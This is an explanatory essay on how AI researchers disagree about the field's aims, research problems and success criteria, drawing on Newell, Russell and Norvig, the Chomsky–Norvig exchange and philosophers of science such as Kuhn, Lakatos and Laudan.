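# Disagreement within AI research about what the problem is

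## What AI researchers have been trying to do

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the field that tries to make machines do things that otherwise take a mind, such as holding a conversation, proving a theorem, recognising a face or planning a route. As in any science, its researchers disagree about which methods work. They also disagree about what the field is for, what would count as success and which questions are worth asking, and have done so since at least the time the field was named.

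### The Dartmouth proposal

The name "artificial intelligence" dates from August 1955, when four researchers asked the Rockefeller Foundation to fund a summer of work at Dartmouth College in New Hampshire. John McCarthy taught mathematics at Dartmouth. Marvin Minsky, a junior fellow at Harvard, had built a learning machine out of artificial nerve nets. Nathaniel Rochester had helped design IBM's 701 computer, and Claude Shannon of Bell Laboratories had developed the statistical theory of information. *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* (McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues, 1955) described a two-month study by ten men, based on the conjecture that every feature of intelligence can in principle be "so precisely described that a machine can be ...".

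Under that conjecture, McCarthy and colleagues listed seven topics, among them language, nets of artificial neurons, self-improvement, abstraction and creativity. They hoped for a "significant advance" on one or more of them by the end of the summer, but did not say what would count as one or offer a mechanical test for intelligence. The omission is a little odd, because under the fourth topic, the theory of how large a calculation has to be, they called a problem well-defined if a mechanical test can tell whether a proposed answer is valid.

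Each of the four also attached his own plan, and the plans had different aims. Shannon wanted to build mathematical models of brains and of simple environments for them to adapt to. Minsky wanted a machine that would form an internal model of its surroundings and test solutions in that model before acting. McCarthy planned to study how language relates to intelligence, and Rochester asked how a machine could show originality.

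The researchers who met at Dartmouth in the summer of 1956 did not combine these plans. In *The Dartmouth Conference* (1987), McCarthy recalled that people came for short periods, not all overlapping, and that there was "no real joint work". In *The Dartmouth Workshop*, written fifty years after the event, he mainly blamed the participants' tendency to keep to the research agendas they had arrived with. He put less blame on the funding, although the foundation had paid only half of what the organisers asked for.

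### From an aim to a research problem

An *aim* is what a researcher wants the work to achieve. Nobody can work on an aim directly, and machine translation helps show why. Work on it started in the early 1950s. Allen Newell recalled in *Intellectual Issues in the History of Artificial Intelligence* (1982) that people at first saw it as part of the effort to build intelligent machines, but it later became a separate field, computational linguistics.

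Suppose a team wants to help people read newspapers in languages they never learned. It first has to choose a target, such as translating Russian news articles into English. It also has to set limits on how a program may reach the target, perhaps by ruling out human editors and requiring an answer within a minute. Finally, it needs a *success criterion*, the standard for accepting or rejecting a proposed solution. The team might accept a program if bilingual judges find no more errors in its translations than in a professional translator's. A target, limits and a success criterion together make up a *research problem*. Choosing all three is called *problem framing*, and it turns a broad aim into something people can work on.

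Bilingual judges are slow and expensive, so the team might also put together a *benchmark*, which is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that lets researchers compare AI systems. The tasks could be a thousand articles to translate, each paired with a professional translation, and the rule could give points for every phrase that the program's version shares with the professional's. A program can score well on the benchmark and still fail the success criterion. For example, if it drops the word "not" from a sentence, it loses very few points, but the judges would call the sentence wrong.

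Suppose a psychologist uses the same thousand articles to study how bilingual people translate. She also wants a program that translates them, but it may use only what a human translator could know and remember. She would judge it by whether it slows down and makes mistakes where people do, so a fast, flawless translation that would please the first team would be a failure for her.

### Five aims

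The most familiar aim is to build useful systems. Newell's examples are DENDRAL, from the late 1960s, and MYCIN, from the mid-1970s. DENDRAL worked out a molecule's structural formula from its mass spectrogram, a record of the masses of the fragments it breaks into. MYCIN diagnosed illnesses. Such a system succeeds if it gives a chemist or a doctor the correct answer to a question that comes up in their work. Reasoning the way a human expert would matters only if it helps to get the answer.

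Researchers who want to explain natural intelligence judge a program by whether its steps match a person's, so a correct answer reached in some other way doesn't help them. Newell and his colleague Herbert Simon built a program called the General Problem Solver, or GPS, and were not satisfied when it solved problems correctly. According to Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig in *What Is AI?*, a section of their textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, the two men cared more about whether the order and timing of the program's steps matched those of human subjects working on the same problems. As McCarthy remembered it, they had already made this kind of comparison at Dartmouth in 1956, between the output of an earlier program, the Logic Theory Machine, and records of students at work. The students were not supposed to understand the logic, only to manipulate symbols according to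 rules.

Other researchers have looked for computational techniques that work across many tasks, and they judge a technique by how widely it applies. By Newell's account, the main AI programs had turned out by 1965 to share one such technique, which became known as heuristic search. A program using it treats a problem as a large set of possible steps and uses rules of thumb to decide which step to try next. Resolution, a way of proving theorems mechanically in formal logic, appeared in the same years as a rival. Researchers soon applied it to answering questions, planning a robot's movements and writing programs, and for a time it seemed that a resolution prover might be the central part of any general AI system. But within a few years resolution had run into its limits. Newer provers were more powerful than earlier ones, yet they still managed only trivial tasks, because they had no good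 way to use knowledge about how to solve a particular kind of problem.

McCarthy wanted to build general intelligence, which he called human-level AI, with common sense at its centre. In 2006 he granted that engineers had had great success with programs for particular tasks such as playing chess, but he thought this fell short of the aim because chess programs "do not know that they are chess programs". Success would be a machine with the everyday knowledge and reasoning that people carry from one situation to the next, though he gave no test for it. An episode that Newell described shows how this aim changes the value of a piece of work. From the mid-1960s, a good part of the field turned from hard tasks to little puzzles, such as how a monkey could get some bananas. These would have seemed too slight ten years earlier, but they became respectable because the goal had changed from performing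 well on a difficult task to understanding common sense.

A fifth aim is to make AI safe and beneficial. Russell and Norvig start from what they call the standard model of AI, in which people give a machine an objective and the machine pursues it. This works for chess, where the objective comes with the game, but it works badly for a self-driving car. Every road carries some risk, so a car with a strict goal of safety would never leave the garage. Somebody has to decide how much risk to accept for a quicker trip, how far the car may annoy other drivers, and how hard it may brake with a passenger on board. The value alignment problem is Russell and Norvig's name for the task of making the machine's objective agree with what people really want. Success would mean that the two agree, which is harder to check than a chess result because people find it difficult to state in advance everything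 they want.

People have had other aims for AI besides these five, and the five overlap. But each has its own standard for a good result, so the same program can do well by one standard and badly by another.

### Thinking or acting, humanly or rationally

Russell and Norvig sort the field by two questions. The first is whether intelligence lies in thought or in behaviour. The second is whether to judge it against human beings or against an ideal of rationality, which they describe as doing the right thing. The answers combine into four approaches, each of which has had followers and research programmes.

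| | Standard: human beings | Standard: ideal rationality |
|---|---|---|
| **Thinking** | Cognitive modelling: the program reasons as people do | "Laws of thought": the program draws only correct inferences |
| **Acting** | The Turing test: an interrogator who exchanges written messages with the program cannot tell it from a person | The rational agent: the program acts so as to get the best expected outcome |

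Work in the left-hand column requires experiments on people, while work in the right-hand column mostly uses mathematics and engineering. Russell and Norvig argue for the bottom right corner. They point out that correct inference is only one way of acting well, since a person who jerks a hand away from a hot stove has not deduced anything. They also prefer this approach because rationality has an exact mathematical definition and fidelity to human behaviour does not. They add that the rational-agent approach has prevailed for most of the field's history. That may well be right, but they are hardly neutral, since the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Artificial Intelligence* entry describes them as the approach's chief proponents.

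The mathematics is worth a look, because it shows how much the approach leaves open. In Russell's version, an agent is a function $f$ that turns what the agent has perceived so far into an action. Put it in a class of environments $\mathbf{E}$ and its actions produce a sequence of states, to which a performance measure $U$ gives a score. Write $V(f, \mathbf{E}, U)$ for the score one should expect. The perfectly rational agent is then the function with the highest expected score:

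$$f_{\text{opt}} = \arg\max_{f} V(f, \mathbf{E}, U)$$

No real computer can run such an agent for any but simple tasks. Flawless chess is easy to specify and hopeless to compute. Russell therefore prefers a bounded version, which looks for the best program $P$ among all the programs $\mathcal{P}(M)$ that a given machine $M$ can run:

$$P_{\text{opt},M} = \arg\max_{P \in \mathcal{P}(M)} V(\text{Agent}(P,M), \mathbf{E}, U)$$

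Whoever uses this formula has to choose the environments, the machine and the performance measure, which correspond fairly closely to the target, the limits and the success criterion of a research problem. The rules of chess settle most of these choices for a chess program, but the designer of a household robot has to make them. Two designers who both believe in rational agents may choose so differently that they have no research problem in common.

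Researchers also do not fit neatly into the four categories. Those who study planning often work on reasoning in the abstract and, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, hope that others will build their results into systems that act. The scheme also has no category for work meant to be useful. DENDRAL belongs under acting rationally, if anywhere, but the chemists who used it wanted to know the structure of a molecule.

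### Mixed from the start

Newell wrote his history of the field as a list of its quarrels. He collected the either-or questions that had divided AI researchers from one another or from their neighbours, gave each a starting date and, where he could, a date of death. He counted about thirty in AI's first quarter-century, with some fifteen alive at any one time. Many concern method, such as whether a program should do one thing at a time or many things at once. Four of them concern what the work is for:

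- simulation of human intelligence versus engineering analysis of the task (from 1955);
- replacing humans versus helping them (from 1960);
- engineering versus science (from 1965);
- toy tasks versus real tasks (from 1975).

In 1982 Newell considered all four still open. He thought the first had caused no crisis but had probably made researchers understand one another less well. They found a niche, stayed in it, and knew only superficially how others worked.

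Newell's list calls for some caution. He had taken sides in several of these quarrels, as he told his readers, he called his dates highly approximate, and he had no rule for what counted as an issue. But the oldest of the four issues, simulation against engineering analysis, does appear in a document from the time. In his plan for Dartmouth, written a year before the conference met, Rochester described two ways to get originality out of a machine. One was to find out how the brain produces it and copy that. The other was to take a class of real problems that call for originality and look for a program that solves them.

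Soon afterwards the same difference came up over a finished program, the Logic Theory Machine, which proved theorems with rules of thumb. A logician named Wang then wrote a program that drew on known results in mathematical logic and did much better. He argued that anyone who wants good theorem-provers should analyse the problem properly before programming. Newell reports that AI researchers defended the weaker program by stressing the importance of finding out how humans would solve such problems. That reply was compatible with Wang's results, but it would have been more convincing if they had said beforehand that speed and power did not matter.

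In the 1970s, researchers who called for an end to toy tasks, such as stacking children's blocks, had different aims. Some wanted applications. Others wanted better basic science, and argued that a task people do for a living is sure to demand intelligence, while a made-up puzzle may not.

Researchers do not divide into separate groups by aim. Rochester had put most of his effort into studying the brain, but when simulated nerve nets failed to produce originality, he planned to write a program for a limited class of problems instead. Newell spent years matching programs to human subjects and also helped to identify heuristic search as a general technique. In an article for laymen, McCarthy (2007) defined AI as the "science and engineering" of making intelligent machines, and described using computers to understand human intelligence as a similar and related task.

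## What makes a disagreement one about the problem

A *disagreement about the problem* is a dispute over the target, the limits or the success criterion of a research problem, or over how much these matter. People can agree on every result and still have one. The defenders of the Logic Theory Machine, who wanted to know how people prove theorems, had this kind of disagreement with Wang. A *disagreement about the solution* is a dispute between people who share a research problem but differ on what solves it. If everyone had wanted the fastest theorem-prover, timing the programs would have settled the dispute.

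### Four things to differ over

Most of the examples come from a long quarrel about the study of language. In 2011, at a symposium for MIT's 150th birthday, the linguist Noam Chomsky criticised researchers who build statistical models of language. He said their notion of success was new to science, one that "interprets success as approximating unanalyzed data". Peter Norvig, the co-author of Russell's textbook, answered him at length in *On Chomsky and the Two Cultures of Statistical Learning*.

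Chomsky and Norvig differ first over what to study. Chomsky wrote in 1965 that linguistics is about a mental reality underlying behaviour, and that what people say and write may be evidence about that reality but cannot be the subject of a serious discipline. For Norvig, what people say and write is the subject. A perfect model of written English would achieve Norvig's aim, but it would give Chomsky at best some evidence about the mental reality he wants to understand.

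Limits on a solution are easier to overlook. Chomsky objected that a child cannot learn a billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a statistical model, in a childhood of a hundred million seconds, which would mean learning ten a second. Norvig replied that nobody thinks children learn them one by one. Both treated the length of childhood as relevant because they were discussing how people learn language. An engineer building a translation service has no such limit and can train a program on more text than anyone could read in a lifetime. Nickles (1978), in *Scientific Problems and Constraints*, asked how far the constraints on a solution determine what the problem is. Here they determine much of it, because without the limit on learning time, the work is no longer about how children learn language.

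Norvig illustrates disagreement about the success criterion with a rule English schoolchildren learn, "I before E, except after C". He checked it against a trillion words and found that plain "I before E" is correct about 79% of the time. Adding "except after C" lowers this to about 75%, because of words like "science", "society" and "ancient". By his estimate, a table with the probability of every four-letter sequence could be far more accurate than either version, but nobody would learn from it how English spelling works. So whether the table is a better theory than the rule depends on whether a theory should predict well or be short enough to understand.

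People can also agree on a target, its limits and its success criterion but disagree about whether the problem is important. In *What Is AI?*, a 2021 conversation published by the website AIhub, the machine-learning researcher Michael Jordan and the brain scientist Stephen Hanson discussed AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that had beaten a Korean champion at the board game Go. Jordan called AlphaGo impressive, and he didn't suggest that winning was the wrong test for a Go program. But he described DeepMind's work on games as "a parlour trick", and wanted the field to build large systems that improve people's lives, for example in transport or finance.

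This way of breaking down problems has to cover those that call for an explanation as well as those that call for a product. Elliott (2019), in *Research Problems*, complained that philosophers had mostly studied intellectual problems, often defining them by their relation to a theory, and that no existing account also covered practical problems. AI research has many problems of both kinds, sometimes within one project.

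### If both sides accepted every result

A dispute is at least partly about the problem if the two sides would still disagree after accepting every experimental result, including results that nobody has obtained yet. Future results have to be included, since two people who have read the same papers may disagree only because a decisive experiment hasn't been run.

The philosopher Charles Stevenson similarly distinguished disagreement in belief from disagreement in attitude in ethics (discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Charles Leslie Stevenson*). According to Oxford University Press's summary of his argument, scientific methods can normally settle disagreements in belief, but people who agree on all the facts may still be in conflict. Stevenson added that attitudes determine which disputed beliefs are relevant to a conflict. This applies quite well to research. How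 often a translation program makes the same mistakes as a learner is a matter of fact, but only someone who wants to understand learners has a reason to count them.

Nobody has all the results, so nobody can run the test literally. The practical substitute is to ask each side, before the next experiment, which result would change their minds. Researchers who can name one probably disagree about the solution, while those who can't may have a different aim or may just be stubborn. It helps to ask someone who seems stubborn what they would do with a success by the other side's standard, because if they would use it, they share more of the problem than they admit.

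### An invented example

In this invented example, two teams build programs that translate Russian sentences into English. One team's program, System A, gets 92% of the sentences right. None of its parts correspond to anything a linguist would recognise, and it explains nothing about how people translate.

System B gets 70% right, but it makes mistakes typical of human learners. Russian has no words for "a" and "the", so Russian speakers who learn English tend to leave them out, and so does system B. The team tries ten such tests, each for one typical learner error, and B makes the error in eight of them and A in none.

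An engineer and a psychologist both accept all of these results. The engineer says that A is progress and B is a poor translator, while the psychologist says that B is progress and that she has learned nothing from A.

A little arithmetic helps to locate the disagreement. Suppose each of them scores a system by a weighted average, with a weight $w$ on the share of correct sentences and the remaining $1-w$ on the share of tests in which the system errs as learners do. The scores are

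$$S_A = 0.92\,w, \qquad S_B = 0.70\,w + 0.80\,(1-w).$$

A has the higher score whenever $w$ is above roughly 0.78. If the engineer sets $w$ at 0.9, A wins by 0.83 to 0.71. If the psychologist sets it at 0.3, B wins by 0.77 to 0.28. The 0.92, the 0.70 and the 0.80 came from experiments, but no further experiment on the two systems will determine $w$, because it represents what each researcher wants from them. Real researchers' preferences are rarely as tidy as a weight, and the psychologist may not care about accuracy at all once a program is good enough to make recognisable mistakes.

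The engineer might instead have said that ten tests are too few to show that B resembles a human learner. That would be a doubt about the facts, and the team could answer it with a hundred more tests.

Hanson told Jordan a story that comes close to this example. At a conference, probably in 2017, he saw researchers from Google present a translation program whose results amazed him. He asked how they dealt with syntax, and they said they did not know much about it and were not really working with a linguist. Hanson found this frightening, though he did not dispute the results. Jordan's first reaction was that such a program would not do well in the real world, and Hanson replied that it already had. Jordan had made a prediction that a fact could refute. The program's success did not resolve Hanson's complaint, because he wanted an account of language and the program did not come with one.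 This is one man's recollection of a conversation at a poster, but it shows that the invented psychologist is not so far-fetched.

### Forecasts, words and division of labour

Differing forecasts can look like differing aims. Suppose the psychologist prefers B because she expects programs that learn as people do to eventually translate best, while the engineer expects B never to get past 75%. They share a criterion for success but disagree about which program will meet it. The engineer should switch to B if it reaches 95% in five years, and the psychologist should give it up if it gets stuck at 75%. Their dispute is about the solution, even if both of them talk about the "right direction for the field".

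A *verbal dispute*, which disappears once the parties stop using a word in two senses, can also look like a disagreement about the problem. If the engineer and the psychologist replaced "progress" with "more useful" and "more informative about people", they would agree that A is more useful and B more informative. If they still argued over which team should get next year's grant, their disagreement would not be merely verbal. Shared words can also hide a disagreement. *Stop treating `AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) warns of terms that give a false impression of consensus about the field's goals.

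Researchers can have different aims without disagreeing. *Research Community Perspectives on "Intelligence" and Large Language Models* (Højer, Jakobsen and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 303 researchers in fields from language processing to neuroscience. Only 16.2% gave developing intelligent systems as a research goal, while most aimed to add to scientific knowledge. This difference in aims is not enough to show that they disagree.

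According to *A Normative Theory of Disagreement*, two people disagree if and only if they have different attitudes and, given some project they share, this difference gives at least one of them a reason to change their mind. The engineer and the psychologist have no such project if they work in separate departments with separate funding. They acquire one when they join the same hiring committee, or have to decide together which results belong in a textbook on AI. So whether two researchers disagree can depend on which of their shared projects one has in mind. Jordan was willing to divide the labour. He told Hanson that research into how layered neural networks work was "of no interest to me, but I am glad people are working on it".

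### Judging differently and picturing differently

Some disputes persist because the parties picture the same thing in different ways. Oktar, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023), in *Dimensions of Disagreement*, a draft that had not been peer-reviewed, distinguish *divergence* from *misalignment*. Divergence means judging the same object differently. Galileo and Pope Urban VIII diverged over whether the sun is at the centre of the universe. If $P_G(S)$ and $P_U(S)$ are the probabilities the two men gave this claim, their divergence is $|P_G(S)-P_U(S)|$.

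Misalignment here refers to people representing the same object differently, not to whether an AI system acts as it should. One way to measure it is to ask two people how similar various pairs of things are and compare their answers. Astronomers who put the earth at the centre and astronomers who put the sun there had quite different pictures of the universe, but they made much the same predictions about where the planets would appear in the sky and about whether an eclipse would occur on a given date.

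Such pictures can also move people's views further apart when they look at the same data. The stars appear to be the same size all year round. Astronomers who put the earth at the centre expected this, since the stars would always be equally far away. Their opponents also expected it, because they thought the stars were so distant that the earth's movement around the sun would make no visible difference. Oktar and colleagues point out that each group could reasonably count the observation as support for its own view.

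Two people who still disagree after seeing the same data do not necessarily disagree about the problem. The astronomers all wanted to know how the heavens are arranged, and a measurement for which their theories predicted different results could have helped to decide between them. The test therefore has to cover every possible result, not only those already available. Conversely, the engineer and the psychologist may agree completely about how system A works and still disagree about whether anyone should build another one.

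### Symbolic AI and neural networks

The best-known disagreement in AI, between symbolic AI and deep learning, is harder to classify. Symbolic AI represents knowledge explicitly, in statements or rules, and draws conclusions from it by logic or probability. To find a dog in a photograph, a symbolic program would need some description of dogs and a way to reason about what is in the image. With a neural network, the same task becomes one of fitting a function, a little like drawing the best curve through points on a graph. The inputs are the pixels, the output is the word "dog", and a training procedure adjusts the network's parameters until the outputs are mostly right. Deep learning uses such networks with many layers.

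In March 2020 the psychologist Gary Marcus, a critic of deep learning, debated Danny Lange, who ran AI at the software company Unity. MIT Technology Review published an edited transcript as *A debate between AI experts shows a battle over the technology’s future* (2020). Marcus wanted systems that combine deep learning with symbolic methods and perhaps with things nobody has thought of yet. Lange did not, and he compared copying the brain to building a mechanical horse in the 18th century when people wanted faster transport. The interviewer then suggested that the two men fundamentally disagreed about the goal of AI.

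Most of what they said does not support that. Lange's horse argument is about method, and it only works if both sides want to get somewhere faster. Marcus answered the interviewer by raising a factual question, whether deep learning does what people want it to do. His evidence was a program, popularized by DeepMind, that played the video game Breakout better than people. He said that when the robotics company Vicarious moved the paddle by a few pixels, the program could no longer play well, because it had no concept of a paddle. Lange blamed such weaknesses on the limited data and computing power of the time. They also disagreed about doctored images that fool a network. Lange thought that training on far more images, and more varied ones, would fix this, while Marcus expected that there would always be cases nobody had prepared for. These disagreements are about the solution, as it stood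 in 2020, and better systems can settle them.

Lange's last word is more ambiguous. He saw the big difference as whether human engineers give the system its intelligence or the system learns it for itself. If he values learning only as the best way to produce intelligence, he should accept a hand-written program that did everything as well. If he would reject that program because people had put the intelligence in, then learning is one of his limits on what counts as a solution, and he and Marcus were working on different problems. Marcus's position is ambiguous in the same way. He said that people are the only model we have of a system with deep understanding. A network that coped with every change to the paddle, without any concept of a paddle, would satisfy him if he wants understanding as a means to reliable play, but not if he wants it for its own sake.

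The disagreement about the problem is plainer in machine translation. Early work served government intelligence, where a mistranslation could cause a political crisis, and many researchers expected that a program would have to understand a text before it could translate it. Someone who opens a French web page without knowing French is happy with any version that gives the gist. A researcher who wanted programs to understand text can accept every accuracy figure for neural translation and still say that the original problem is open. Similarly, if a program recommends surgery, some people will ask only how often its recommendations are correct, while others will not accept the program until it can explain its recommendations. Both groups can read the same hospital records and still apply different success criteria.

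### Are these disputes really about facts?

Some readers will suspect that every dispute about aims is really a factual dispute. On this view, AI researchers want broadly the same things but have different hunches about what will work. The psychologist would say she values explanation, but only because she thinks it eventually leads to better programs.

In 1957 Chomsky argued that statistical models could not capture the difference between "colorless green ideas sleep furiously", which is grammatical, and the same words in reverse, which are not. Norvig reports that Fernando Pereira trained a statistical model on newspaper text and found the grammatical sentence 200,000 times more probable than the reversed one. Norvig repeated the experiment with a cruder model and books published before 1955, and got a factor of about 10,000. These results remove Chomsky's reason for rejecting statistical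 models without requiring any discussion of the aims of linguistics.

Even a preference for insight may rest on predictions. Norvig imagines the justices of the US Supreme Court all shaking hands with one another. The number of handshakes among $n$ justices is $n(n-1)/2$, but a table could also list the answers for zero to nine justices. The formula and the table agree on every case that can arise in a court of nine. Most people would call the formula the better explanation, partly because it would still give the answer, 45, if Congress added a tenth justice, a case the table doesn't cover. Beliefs and aims also tend to go together. In the survey by Højer and colleagues, respondents who wanted to create intelligent systems were more likely than the others to call current systems intelligent, though the survey cannot show whether the belief or the aim came first.

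But the suspicion is wrong as a general rule, because whether something will work depends on what it is meant to do. Marcus's question to Lange, whether deep learning does what we want, has a factual answer only once we have specified what we want. Norvig has the same difficulty when he tries to answer Chomsky with facts. He notes, a little apologetically, that the intellectual descendants of Shannon's theory bring in several trillion dollars a year and those of Chomsky's well under a billion. Chomsky could accept both figures without changing his position. Norvig also looked through one issue each of *Science* and *Cell*, and the 2010 Nobel Prizes, and judged that all of the work was more about accurate modelling than insight. He admits that this judgement is ill-defined and that he may be biased. Even if he is right about what scientists publish and reward, Chomsky's claim was about what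 they should be trying to do.

A sceptic can say that Chomsky must want explanations for the sake of some further benefit that everyone would agree on. That could be true of any particular person, but it fits Chomsky badly, since on Norvig's reading he considers engineering success irrelevant to science. The sceptic would also have to show it for every researcher, which no one has done.

It still makes sense to look for the factual part of a dispute first, because experiments can address it and it is often larger than the parties think. Facts can also count against an aim without settling what should replace it. For instance, the aim may turn out to be impossible to reach, a kind of criticism that the philosopher of science Larry Laudan took seriously. If it turned out that no program can both translate nearly perfectly and make a learner's mistakes, the engineer and the psychologist would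 know that one program could not serve them both, but they would still have to decide which program to build.

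## How it differs from ordinary scientific disagreement

Scientists end many of their disagreements, though some take decades. There is a simple argument that a disagreement about the problem is harder to end:

1. Ordinary scientific disagreements end because the two sides share standards for judging the evidence.
2. A disagreement about the problem removes some of those standards, because the sides differ over what a good result would be.
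3. So evidence alone cannot end a disagreement about the problem.

The argument has a gap. Even if shared standards usually end disputes, something else might end them too, and then the conclusion doesn't follow.

### Continental drift

Early in the twentieth century, the German meteorologist Alfred Wegener proposed that the continents move. According to Oreskes in *Continental Drift*, he was trying to explain why similar fossils turn up on continents an ocean apart, and why rocks record climates that do not fit their present locations. Wegener's opponents wanted to explain the same fossils. In 1933 the geologists Charles Schuchert and Bailey Willis suggested that strips of land, like the isthmus of Panama today, had once joined the continents and later sunk. They had no evidence for these strips apart from the fossils, so they must have thought the fossils needed explaining.

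New evidence reopened the question in the 1950s, when British geophysicists found that rocks had moved relative to the earth's magnetic poles. Others then worked out a test. If new sea floor forms at mid-ocean ridges and spreads outwards, and the earth's magnetic field reverses from time to time, the floor should carry parallel stripes of rock with alternating magnetism. By 1966 British and American scientists had confirmed this prediction. According to *What Kind of Revolution Occurred in Geology*, geologists accepted that continents move "almost literally overnight".

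The two sides in the dispute over continental drift were trying to explain the same thing, but Oreskes shows that they did not share all their standards for judging a theory about it. American geologists had learned to weigh several hypotheses at once and to keep close to their observations, and they thought Wegener had started with his theory and then looked for support. They also used present conditions as a guide to the past, and drift would make that guide less reliable. Drift also seemed to contradict their model of how the earth's crust floats, which gave precise predictions across the United States. Between the 1920s and the 1960s geologists loosened or gave up these commitments, and Oreskes thinks this allowed new evidence to reopen the debate.

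Laudan and Laudan (1989), in *Dominance and the Disunity of Method*, go further and deny that scientists need uniform standards to reach a consensus. Their main example is also geophysics, and their explanation is dominance. A theory dominates its rivals if it does better by every standard that anyone in the field uses. Write $S_i(T)$ for how well theory $T$ does by standard $i$. Then $T$ dominates $T'$ when

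$$S_i(T) > S_i(T') \quad \text{for every } i.$$

Everyone can then choose $T$, each for their own reasons.

The same thing could happen to the engineer and the psychologist who disagreed about two translation programs. Suppose a third program, system C, has a switch. In one position it gets 95% of sentences right, and in the other it makes the typical learner's error in nine tests out of ten. With a weight $w$ on accuracy, its score is

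$$S_C = 0.95\,w + 0.90\,(1-w),$$

which is higher than the scores of systems A and B for every $w$ between 0 and 1. Both researchers would choose C without ever agreeing on $w$. They would still want different things from it, but they would have no reason to argue over which program to fund.

Evidence can settle a disagreement between people with different aims if one option is best by everyone's standards, but it would be unwise to count on this in AI. Geologists were choosing between theories of a single earth, and a theory that is roughly true tends to do well by many standards at once. There is no similar reason to expect a program built to translate accurately to also make the mistakes a learner makes.

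### Rival schools

The idea that a field's standards come with its way of working comes mainly from Kuhn's *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962). Kuhn used *paradigm* to mean an achievement that a scientific community accepts as a model, such as Newton's work on optics, together with the methods and standards that students absorb from it, including which problems are legitimate and what counts as solving them. Most research then extends the paradigm and makes it more precise, which Kuhn called normal science.

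A field has rival schools before it has its first paradigm. Kuhn's chapter *The Route to Normal Science* describes the study of electricity in the early eighteenth century, when each school took the effects it could explain best as the important ones. One group thought attraction and the production of electricity by rubbing were the basic effects. It treated repulsion as a sort of mechanical rebound and put off studying conduction, the passage of electricity through a body. Another group considered attraction and repulsion equally basic. A third started from conduction and thought of electricity as a fluid, but had trouble explaining several cases of attraction and repulsion.

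Because the third school thought of electricity as a fluid, some of its members tried to bottle it, which led to the Leyden jar, a device that stores electric charge. Benjamin Franklin's theory became the field's paradigm mainly because it explained the jar, although it could not explain why two negatively charged bodies repel each other. After that, electricians no longer had to argue about first principles in every book and could spend their time on precise experiments.

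One disagreement that survived began in 1759, when Robert Symmer proposed two electrical fluids instead of Franklin's one. Electricians remained divided for years, but they soon concluded that no experiment could distinguish the two versions and carried on with their work. Shared standards therefore do not guarantee that evidence will settle every disagreement, but they can make it easier for researchers to keep working when it does not.

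Kuhn thought that standards come into dispute again when a new paradigm challenges an old one. Each side then uses its own paradigm to defend that paradigm. Such arguments can be very persuasive, but they cannot compel anyone who rejects their starting point, and Kuhn held that there is no standard higher than the assent of the relevant community. This supports the claim that a disagreement about the problem removes some of the standards, though it doesn't remove all of them. Hempel, in *Scientific Rationality*, notes that Kuhn accepted that general considerations influence scientists' choices, and described them as shared preferences or values. *Rationality and Paradigm Change in Science* quotes a passage in which Kuhn says that people can honour the same values and still apply them differently. Two researchers who both want accuracy and simplicity have something to discuss even if they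 rank the two differently.

### Behaviourism and cognitive psychology

Twentieth-century schools of psychology disagreed even about what to explain, whereas the eighteenth-century electricians all wanted to know what electricity was. In 1913 John B. Watson declared that the goal of psychology was to predict and control behaviour. B. F. Skinner, the leading behaviourist of a later generation, wrote in 1953 that he objected to inner states because they were irrelevant to an analysis of how behaviour depends on its circumstances, not because they did not exist. Cognitive psychologists, who became influential from the late 1950s, wanted to know how the mind stores and uses information, and treated behaviour mostly as evidence about that.

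A 1930 experiment by Edward Tolman and C. H. Honzik shows how this difference affects the way researchers interpret a result. They put rats in a maze every day. Some rats always found food at the end, some never did, and a third group found food only from the eleventh day. The third group had made many mistakes until then, but very soon after first finding food they did as well as the rats that had always found it. Tolman, who called himself a behaviourist, concluded that they had learned the layout of the maze before they had any reason to show it. A cognitive psychologist will want to know how a rat stores such a map, while a follower of Skinner can accept all the data and still say that the useful question is which history of feeding produces which behaviour.

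The psychologists disagreed about what to explain, but they shared some factual questions, so part of their dispute was about the solution. Some learning theorists held that animals learn only when they get a reward, and Tolman's experiments with rats were evidence against this. In 1959 Chomsky attacked Skinner's account of language, arguing among other things that it failed to explain what people say, which was a failure by Skinner's own standard. The geologists' dispute was mixed too, since they agreed on what to explain but differed over method. They converged within a few years, whereas Skinner's followers founded their own journal in 1958, and it is still published. Kuhn observed that people who will not accept a new paradigm often have to work in isolation or join another group.

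### Lakatos and the passage of time

People can easily mistake an unfinished dispute for one that evidence cannot settle. The philosopher Imre Lakatos gave a reason for patience in 1970, when he argued that scientists should judge whole *research programmes*, meaning series of theories with a common core. Newton's programme had the laws of motion as its core, along with auxiliary hypotheses, for instance about how to measure mass. When a prediction fails, scientists usually change an auxiliary hypothesis and keep the core.

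Lakatos did not object to this as long as the programme was progressive, meaning that its new versions predicted unexpected facts and some of the predictions came true. Edmond Halley, for example, used Newton's theory to predict that a comet would return around the end of 1758, and an amateur astronomer saw it that Christmas. Lakatos called a programme degenerating if its changes only accounted for failures after the fact. Because a degenerating programme can recover, he set no deadline for its supporters to give up. This makes his test hard to apply while a dispute is going on, as critics have often complained.

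The test suits the dispute between symbolic AI and neural networks as long as both sides want the same abilities from a machine, but it helps less when they don't. Lakatos gave credit for predicting new facts, whereas a company that builds a popular translation service may not predict anything and may not care. Even in pure science, somebody has to decide which successes matter most. One of Lakatos's examples compares Newton's early theory of light, which concentrated on refraction, with Christiaan Huygens's, which concentrated on interference. An experiment on refraction could favour Newton only for someone who considered refraction the more important problem. A later theory of optics could cover both phenomena, but waiting for a better theory will not settle whether a company should care more about explaining translation or about selling it.

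### Criticising an aim

Larry Laudan's *Science and Values* (1984) argues that a dispute over aims need not come down to taste or power, even if evidence doesn't settle it. The book divides scientific disagreements into three levels: facts, methods and aims. On the simplest picture, a science's aims justify its methods, and its methods justify its factual claims. Suppes's *Review of Larry Laudan, Science and Values* (1986) stresses that for Laudan the three levels continually adjust to one another. Facts can change a method, for example. Once doctors knew that patients may feel better simply because they expect to, they had a reason to run trials in which patients don't know which treatment they are getting.

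Facts and methods can also count against an aim, mainly when the aim is unachievable or conflicts with what scientists do. If no amount of evidence can make a theory about nature completely certain, a scientist who insists on certainty should want something else. Many eighteenth-century scientists said they wanted to keep to what they could observe, yet some of their most successful theories relied on things nobody could observe, such as Franklin's electrical fluid. They had to give up either the theories or the stated aim, and in time the aim changed.

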